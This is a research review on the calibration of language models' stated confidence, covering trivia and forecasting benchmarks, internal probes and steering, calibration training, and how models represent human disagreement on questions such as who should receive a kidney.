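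GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

On the supposedly unanswerable questions, the strong models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. The volunteer was right 28% of the time. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others, in which case 25% was too low. The prompt also gave 25% as the level for a random guess, so a model could state that figure without assessing the question.

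Refusals complicate comparisons between companies. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined to reproduce words from books, mostly on copyright grounds. The researchers counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. This is a sensible way to avoid rewarding refusals, but these models' scores therefore partly reflect copyright policy.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is a harder test because nobody knows the answer when the model states its probability, so the answer can't be in the training data. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers' bots compete with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals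 had led by about 20 points.

The near tie is between teams of the best bots and the best people. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more bots did not help.

These results are impressive next to the overconfidence on trivia and logic tests, but they don't show that the bots were well calibrated, because a forecasting score rewards both knowledge and calibration. If half the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who states 50% for all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster who picks the right side 80% of the time but always states 95% confidence is overconfident by 15 points and still scores better, at 0.18. Metaculus uses a different scoring formula, but the same can happen there. To check calibration, someone would have to count how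 many of the events to which the bots gave, say, 70% happened.

A bot is also more than a language model, since its developer can have it search the news, average several forecasts and adjust the result before submitting it. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 with different search tools, and their scores were too close to tell apart. The separate leaderboard described in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), which tests major models with the same fixed prompt, is a better source for judging the probabilities that a model states by itself.

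The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, replies that on some questions the forecasters receive the current prediction-market price, which is already a good probability estimate. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. A model could do well on such questions by copying the price, and its score would then reflect the market's calibration.

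### A signal of accuracy inside the model

When a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, the model may lack information about its own chance of being right, or that information may not reach the stated number. Miao and Ungar found evidence for the second explanation in three small models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with seven to eight billion parameters.

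They first had each model answer the same questions 50 times each, without mentioning confidence, and recorded how often it was right. They also recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. Then they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these activations, to predict how often the model would be right. In the Qwen base model, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80.

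Next, they asked the model to rate its confidence without giving an answer, and trained another probe to predict the rating. This worked even better. The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe was below 0.04 in every layer of the network, so the stated confidence seems to use very little of the information about accuracy in the model's activations.

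In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are also almost at right angles, so a value near zero means only that the two are unrelated. To check whether they had missed an overlap, the researchers compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The two sets were nearly as far apart as random sets.

To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, they changed it. They asked the same question with eleven different notes attached, some encouraging caution and others certainty. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind ratings below 25% from those behind ratings above 75%. Averaging over questions gives a steering vector $v$, which they add to the activations $h$ while the model writes its rating:

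$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics problems rose from 45% to 86% with $\alpha=0.75$ and fell to 18% with $\alpha=-0.75$. Vectors taken from the base models also worked on the versions trained to follow instructions, so post-training had not removed the direction.

The last step was to choose a separate $\alpha$ for each question. The accuracy probe estimates how likely the model is to be right, and the software picks the amount of steering that should make the model state that estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Much of this improvement comes from the probe, which was trained on questions with known answers. A developer could skip the steering and display the probe's estimate directly, though the steering does show that the model's own words can be made to reflect it.

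Miao and Ungar also report that the model's internal signals for confidence and accuracy became opposed when it was asked for an answer and a rating together. The cosine between a confidence direction and an accuracy direction, calculated differently from the probes, was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this reasoning contamination, which may be a misleading name because their prompt asked for the rating first and they took the measurements before the model had written any reasoning. The conclusion is also in some tension with LifeEval, where reasoning models had by far the best calibration. The stated confidence of larger models may reflect more of what they represent internally about their own accuracy, but nobody has yet repeated these internal measurements on a frontier model.

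### Components that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that push stated confidence up. They studied two models with three billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families:

1. The model answers a factual question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 99.
2. The researchers take a wrong answer and replace it in the transcript with the correct one, leaving everything else unchanged.
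3. They measure how far the model favours high ratings, such as 90, over low ones, such as 10, before and after the replacement.
4. They keep the cases in which the correct answer made the rating drop, and trace which connections inside the network account for the difference.

The chosen cases are unusual because the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. They are useful because they isolate confidence that is unrelated to correctness.

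With only about 3,000 connections in place, less than 0.6% of the total, the networks still reproduced more than 70% of the preference for high ratings. When the researchers removed only those connections, 74% to 79% of the preference disappeared. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same for different sets of questions. This overlap suggests a general tendency to state high confidence regardless of subject.

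The team then reduced the influence of the ten most important components while the model wrote its rating. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, ECE fell by only about a third in Qwen and by 57% in Llama.

The Llama result shows why ECE needs a second measure beside it. The steering strength that lowered ECE to 0.020 gave a Brier score of 0.161. A slightly weaker setting had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The stronger steering had probably made the ratings more alike, so they matched average accuracy but were less informative about individual answers. Zhao and colleagues don't present steering as a replacement for simpler corrections, such as rescaling the stated numbers afterwards. Steering is mainly useful as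 evidence that these components cause the inflated ratings.

### Training a model to state lower confidence

If a model already has information about whether its answers are right, training might teach it to state that information. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, which gave near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions but was right on only 57.2%. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554).

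Cacioli planned to train a model to state its confidence using self-consistency, or how often repeated answers agree. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Counting correct answers requires an answer key, so the method could not rely on agreement alone. The plan, registered in advance, was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, to keep false answers out of the training data.

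The experiment failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%. The model had been either always right or always wrong on 85% of the questions, and the rule removed nearly all the ones it always got wrong. Almost every remaining training example had a stated confidence of 95%, so the model learned to give that number.

In a second run outside the registered plan, Cacioli used all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence figures in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the gain depended on pairing each figure with its own question. But the model's stated confidence became almost binary, nearly always 5% or 95%. Answers given at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so the stated confidence was still too extreme in both directions. Accuracy also dropped to 49.7%, perhaps because the model had trained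 on its own wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues ran into a similar shortage of low confidence in reinforcement learning. In Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, fewer than 5% of replies to mathematics questions had a stated confidence below 50%, and confidence bunched at a few high values even when the answer was wrong. They then trained Qwen3 8B with the reward

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second part is the Brier penalty, so in theory the model should learn to state its true chance of being right. ECE did fall, but AUROC did not improve. When the trained model moved from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

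The cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward, the push toward the value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's internal score for it. If the model states 30% once in a thousand replies, the factor $\pi_i$ is 0.001, and even a large advantage for 30% will hardly register.

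They solve this by teaching the model a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. The target for each reply is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that reply. On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, a right answer has a target of 70% and a wrong one a target of 20%. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these targets average 40%, which matches the success rate. The training set contains equal numbers of replies for every target, and the model learns the confidence from all of them but the reasoning only from the correct ones. This avoids both the missing low values and the imitation of wrong answers in the Gemma experiment. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, the extra step improved calibration and AUROC while accuracy stayed about the same.

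### What readers take from worded confidence

A well-calibrated model helps only if people respond to the confidence it states. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o were right. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to them.

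With ordinary explanations, participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions they also trusted the models too much.

In another experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. But they trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the answer alone, although the extra text did not help them spot mistakes. Adding several paragraphs of perspectives to a model's verdict might therefore make it more convincing, whatever the paragraphs say. The experiment used factual explanations, so this is only a possibility.

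The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" on its least certain answers and "I am sure" on its most certain ones. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right from wrong answers better than with ordinary explanations. This was a reanalysis of existing answers, so no participant used an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and in 82% of cases they chose the same option as the model.

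Saying "I am not sure the answer is A" is of limited use against binary framing, because it lowers a reader's trust in A without indicating what else might be true. Michael and colleagues' prompts for multiple-choice questions are more helpful here because they require the model to give a probability for every option.

### Every question has an answer key

All these tests need an outcome for each question. ECE compares confidence with the share of right answers, the Brier score needs a $z$ of 0 or 1, and the probes and training methods use answers already marked right or wrong. A model is unsure about the colour of the kiosk in Madrid because it lacks information that a photograph would supply, but people may disagree about capital punishment even after seeing all the same evidence. Good calibration on trivia therefore can't show what a model's 60% means on a question like that, or whether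 it means anything.

The scoring rules also leave out replies that don't commit to an option. Michael and colleagues dropped hedged replies, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced unusable replies with a random guess. Both choices are reasonable on a factual test, but when a question has several defensible answers, the best reply may be one that doesn't pick among them.

LifeEval comes closest to measuring a range among people. When a model states a 60% chance that a woman who has reached 70 will die within ten years of a certain age, it is also estimating that about 60% of such women will. Researchers can check that number against a life table, much as they can check an estimate of public opinion against a survey. They can't calculate an ECE or a Brier score for a question such as whether schools should require uniforms, because its answers can't be counted as right or wrong.

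## Stated uncertainty on questions without a right answer

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, a 32-year-old with two children and an 18-year-old with none. Suppose also that 60 out of 100 people would choose the parent and 40 the 18-year-old, and that they would still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. If a model states its uncertainty about this choice as a number, somebody has to decide what would make that number correct.

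### Three standards for one kidney

The easiest standard to test is whether the percentage a model states matches the share of people who agree with an answer. The model should state that about 60% of people would give the kidney to the parent, which a survey can check. The figure only makes sense for a named population, since a survey of parents might give 75%. It also doesn't settle who should get the kidney, because the patients' claims would be the same if opinion shifted to 40% next year.

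A model could instead report its credence in the moral claim that the parent should get the kidney, which is the probability it assigns to that claim. This could be 80% even though people split 60/40, because a strong argument can fail to persuade many people. But nobody can test whether the 80% is calibrated, because moral claims have no answer key. Only consistency can be tested. The credences in "the parent", "the 18-year-old" and "neither has the stronger claim" should add up to 100%, and they shouldn't change when the patients swap places in the prompt. Passing both tests wouldn't show that the credences are reasonable, since a model that assigned 99% to the claim that the taller patient should always get the kidney could also pass.

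The least demanding standard is to label the question as contested. In this example the label would be correct, and a survey could confirm it. But the label doesn't show how people split, and if they split 95/5, it would exaggerate the disagreement. A model that added the label to every question would never miss a contested one, but users couldn't use the label to distinguish contested questions from settled ones.

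Of the three, the share counters binary framing most, because anyone who knows the split is 60/40 also knows the question is contested. When a model can't estimate the share, signaling that the question is contested is a reasonable fallback.

### Scoring a model against people who disagree

Ordinary calibration scores count only the majority's answer as right, so they penalise a model for matching the share of people who gave each answer. Baan and colleagues showed how large the penalty can be, using about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A predictor that reported the human shares had an expected calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained for the task, scored better, at 0.14, although it picked the majority's answer only 74% of the time.

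Temperature scaling, a common fix that adjusts how spread out a model's probabilities are, widened the discrepancy. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but the model's average total variation distance from the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of its predictions were almost exactly right.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the split in people's answers on each item. They check whether the two are equally spread out (equal entropy), whether they rank the options in the same order, and how far apart they are in total variation distance. The table applies these checks to the kidney example, where people split 60/40.

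| Split the model states (parent/18-year-old) | As undecided as people? | Same order? | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 40/60 | Yes | No | 0.20 |
| 95/5 | No | Yes | 0.35 |

The distance is the strictest of these measures, since it is zero only when the model gets the whole split right. The Brier score also works if researchers score the model against each person's answer instead of the majority answer, because stating 60% then gives the best average score. Either way, researchers need many judgments on every question, and most datasets don't have them.

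### Indecision as an answer

A split describes disagreement between people, but a single person can also be undecided. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups to make 15 choices about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while the other group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

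A coin flip didn't just mean that the person saw a tie. If it had, researchers could have recovered the forced answers by dropping the flips or counting each as half a vote for each patient, but neither method worked. In the forced group, the less popular patient got 17% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient got 11% without the flips and 23% with half votes, and both differences from the forced group were statistically significant.

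McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons for indecision from earlier research. The patients may seem too similar, both may have strong claims, both may have weak ones, or each may be better in a different respect. People may also want to avoid responsibility for the decision. A model that only reports being "unsure" omits the reason, which matters because a near tie and a painful trade-off call for different advice.

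A firm choice can also hide indecision. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which eight participants settled difficult cases by a single prominent feature. One of them, "in a spot of indecisiveness", decided by the number of years each patient would live, which a dataset of choices would record as an ordinary preference.

### Models rarely flip the coin

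*Who Gets the Kidney?* compares people with nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 14 choices from the same research. In nine of the choices, the patients differ only in age, drinking or number of dependents. The other five involve trade-offs. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

When they had to pick a patient, people went against the most common choice in 17.3% of answers. The models went against their own most common choice less often, from 0.2% of answers for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models generally agreed with most people about age and drinking but were inconsistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer dependents.

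The choice between the parent and the 18-year-old is one of the 14. GPT-4o gave the kidney to the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it to the parent 97% of the time. Two people who asked different assistants could therefore get opposite recommendations, with no sign in either that the case was close.

The researchers then added "Flip a coin" as a third option, but the models rarely chose it. In checks at the lowest and highest temperatures, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B never chose it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 chose it almost every time at the highest temperature, but many of their replies there were gibberish, so this is very weak evidence of uncertainty. Starting a new chat for each question had a small effect. With new chats, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin in two cases where the patients differed only in drinking.

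The researchers compare 60 answers from one model with answers from many people. This may seem unfair, since one person asked 60 times would also repeat themselves, but they argue that the spread of a model's answers matters because a single deployed model advises many people. The objection doesn't apply to the coin results, because individual people often chose the coin when they had the option.

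### Training models to hesitate

*Who Gets the Kidney?* also tests whether training helps. The data came from 132 people who each made 40 decisions. Four small models trained on each person's first 30 decisions and then predicted the last ten. With the coin available, Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.8%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data (64.4%).

None of the four models flipped the coin before training. Afterwards they flipped it often, but more than 60% of their flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. If people in this dataset flipped the coin about 30% of the time, as in the smaller survey, a model that flipped at random would make about 70% of its flips on decisions where the person had picked a patient. The training seems to have made the models flip more often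 without teaching them which decisions people would leave to the coin.

Some of these errors were unavoidable. The prompts described the patients but not the person deciding, and two people can differ in how hard they find the same case. The researchers therefore added 20 of a person's earlier decisions to the prompts for larger models. With the coin available, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 54.3%, while GPT-4o's fell from 47.5% to 44.5%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 71.1%, so the examples contained useful information that the models did not use.

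Another way to make a model less certain requires no human examples. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026) applies dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, while models answer moral dilemmas. Their total uncertainty can be split as

$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid\theta)+I(Y;\theta)$$

where $Y$ is the answer and $\theta$ the random version of the network that produced it. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid\theta)$ is the average uncertainty within each version, and the mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$ measures how much the versions disagree. Dropout raised the total and significantly improved the match with human choices, but almost all the increase was in mutual information.

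Dropout can make a set of answers more like a set of human answers without making any single answer less confident. Suppose one version of the network gives the parent 95% and another gives the 18-year-old 95%. The two average to an even split, but someone who sees only one reply still gets a nearly certain answer.

### Neutral answers, partisan judges

A model that calls a question debatable may still take a side when it has another job to do. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models roughly 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where the source datasets recorded how people had split, they chose questions on which no more than about 70% agreed. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3.1, and each worked in three roles:

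- **Answering:** the model agreed, disagreed or called the question debatable.
- **Judging:** the model read a short argument for each side, then either picked the better one or declared a tie. In another version it scored each argument separately.
- **Debating:** two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

The models were generally most neutral when answering questions, and all took sides much more often when comparing two arguments. Debate also made them less neutral on most kinds of question, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. Results were mixed when the models gave separate scores. Even the neutral answers depended on the prompt. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the prompt offered neutrality as an option.

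Radharapu and colleagues conclude that current training may produce only a "facade of neutrality". The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the roles involve different questions. Someone can regard the death penalty as an open question and still find one essay about it better than another, and the judges were instructed to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers instead of paragraphs, it became extremely neutral, which suggests that the quality of the arguments had affected its judgments. But it also gave the one-word answers very low scores, so it may have rated them as ties only because it had nothing to assess.

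The practical concern remains despite this objection. Developers use models as judges to train other models, and a judge that regularly prefers the case for one side will reward that side, whatever the reason for its preference. Developers can't assume that a model that answers neutrally will also judge neutrally.

Neutrality isn't always the right goal either. Radharapu and colleagues point out that countries disagree about whether drinking alcohol should be legal, but a developer may still want a model to give a definite answer that fits local law.

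### Predicting where people will disagree

To signal that a question is contested, a model has to recognise that it is. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on texts that several people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who gave a text a certain label and $\hat p$ the share the model predicts. One measure is the correlation across texts between $p(1-p)$ and $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Both expressions are largest at an even split, so a high correlation means the model can tell apart the texts that divide people and those that don't. The other measure is the average error $|p-\hat p|$, which also increases when the model predicts the wrong majority.

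The prompts told the models to consider possible disagreement. Asking a model for the percentage beat sampling ten answers in 95% of 120 matched comparisons when scored by correlation, and in 98% when scored by error on the most divided texts. Sampling was better only at predicting the majority's label. Asking models to state a distribution therefore has an advantage in annotation as well as in surveys.

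Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary post-trained models, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, to DeepSeek-R1 models, whose training rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The prompts included no worked examples. The table averages the results over five datasets and model sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

| | Correlation with real disagreement | Error, random texts | Error, divided texts |
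|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no reasoning | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 models | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Stating 50% every time | – | – | 0.17 at most |

Step-by-step reasoning helped ordinary models, mainly on divided texts. The R1 models did about as well as the ordinary models on random texts but worse than their ordinary counterparts in 82% of comparisons on divided ones, and longer reasoning helped them little. In 40 cases the team read where the two kinds of model differed, the R1 model's response was usually about the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's response took more account of differences between people.

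Reasoning models were also much better calibrated than non-reasoning models when guessing ages at death, so training that improves calibration on factual questions may not improve predictions of disagreement, and may even make them worse.

The last row of the table is for a constant answer of 50%. On the divided texts, the minority was always between a third and a half of the annotators, so this answer can't be off by more than 17 points. Every kind of model did worse on average. The correlations are also low, so a flag based on these predictions would miss many contested texts and mark many uncontested ones. Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better on most of the datasets, but such labels are scarce.

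More recent work uses disagreement between models as the signal. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If $p$ is the share of models that answer yes, $2p(1-p)$ measures their disagreement, from 0 when they all agree to 0.5 at an even split. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts the students classified unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided the students. Two dissenters among the 13 models would produce roughly the higher figure.

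This is useful for deciding which texts a person should check, but it may not carry over to moral questions. Much of the disagreement came from vague instructions. When the researchers wrote clearer rules for one task, agreement between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer rules would not settle a moral question such as who should get the kidney. On everyday advice, models from different families mostly gave the same recommendation even where people split evenly, so agreement between models is a poor sign that people agree.

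Nakamura and colleagues also suggest how to report a result when some items have no settled answer. Suppose that 50 of 100 texts clearly contain moral language, 30 clearly don't, and 20 are unclear. Counting all the unclear texts as no gives 50%, and counting them all as yes gives 70%, so the result is a range from 50% to 70%. Collecting more texts would not remove that range, because it comes from the unclear texts rather than from a small sample.

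### Whether a hedge can hide a verdict

A model can give a balanced number in a one-sided reply. It could state that people split 60/40 over the kidney and then write three paragraphs on the parent's claim. The stated split might even make the recommendation more persuasive, because the model would appear to have weighed both sides. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* gives some support to this worry, since a model's neutral answer did not predict how it would act as a judge.

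The reply to this objection is that one-sided paragraphs do not make an explicit statement of disagreement false or uninformative. A reader who learns that 40 people in 100 would choose the 18-year-old knows that the recommendation is not a consensus and can ask for the other side's reasons.

This defence works for a specific figure about a named population, which a survey could contradict. It works much less well for "reasonable people disagree", which is true of so many questions that readers learn little from it about any one of them. The figure also has to be roughly right. Current models describe public opinion about as accurately as a very small poll, so a rounded share or a range would reflect that accuracy better than "62%".

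*Who Gets the Kidney?* proposes going further and showing several plausible recommendations, each with its frequency. It also proposes allowing a system to abstain and recording when it does. Showing the recommendations side by side answers the objection more directly than a percentage, because the case for the 18-year-old would appear in the reply itself. The researchers have not tested these proposals on readers. A simple trial would remove the percentages and hedges from a set of replies and ask people which patient each one favours. If nearly everyone named the parent, that would show the replies had favoured the parent despite their hedges.
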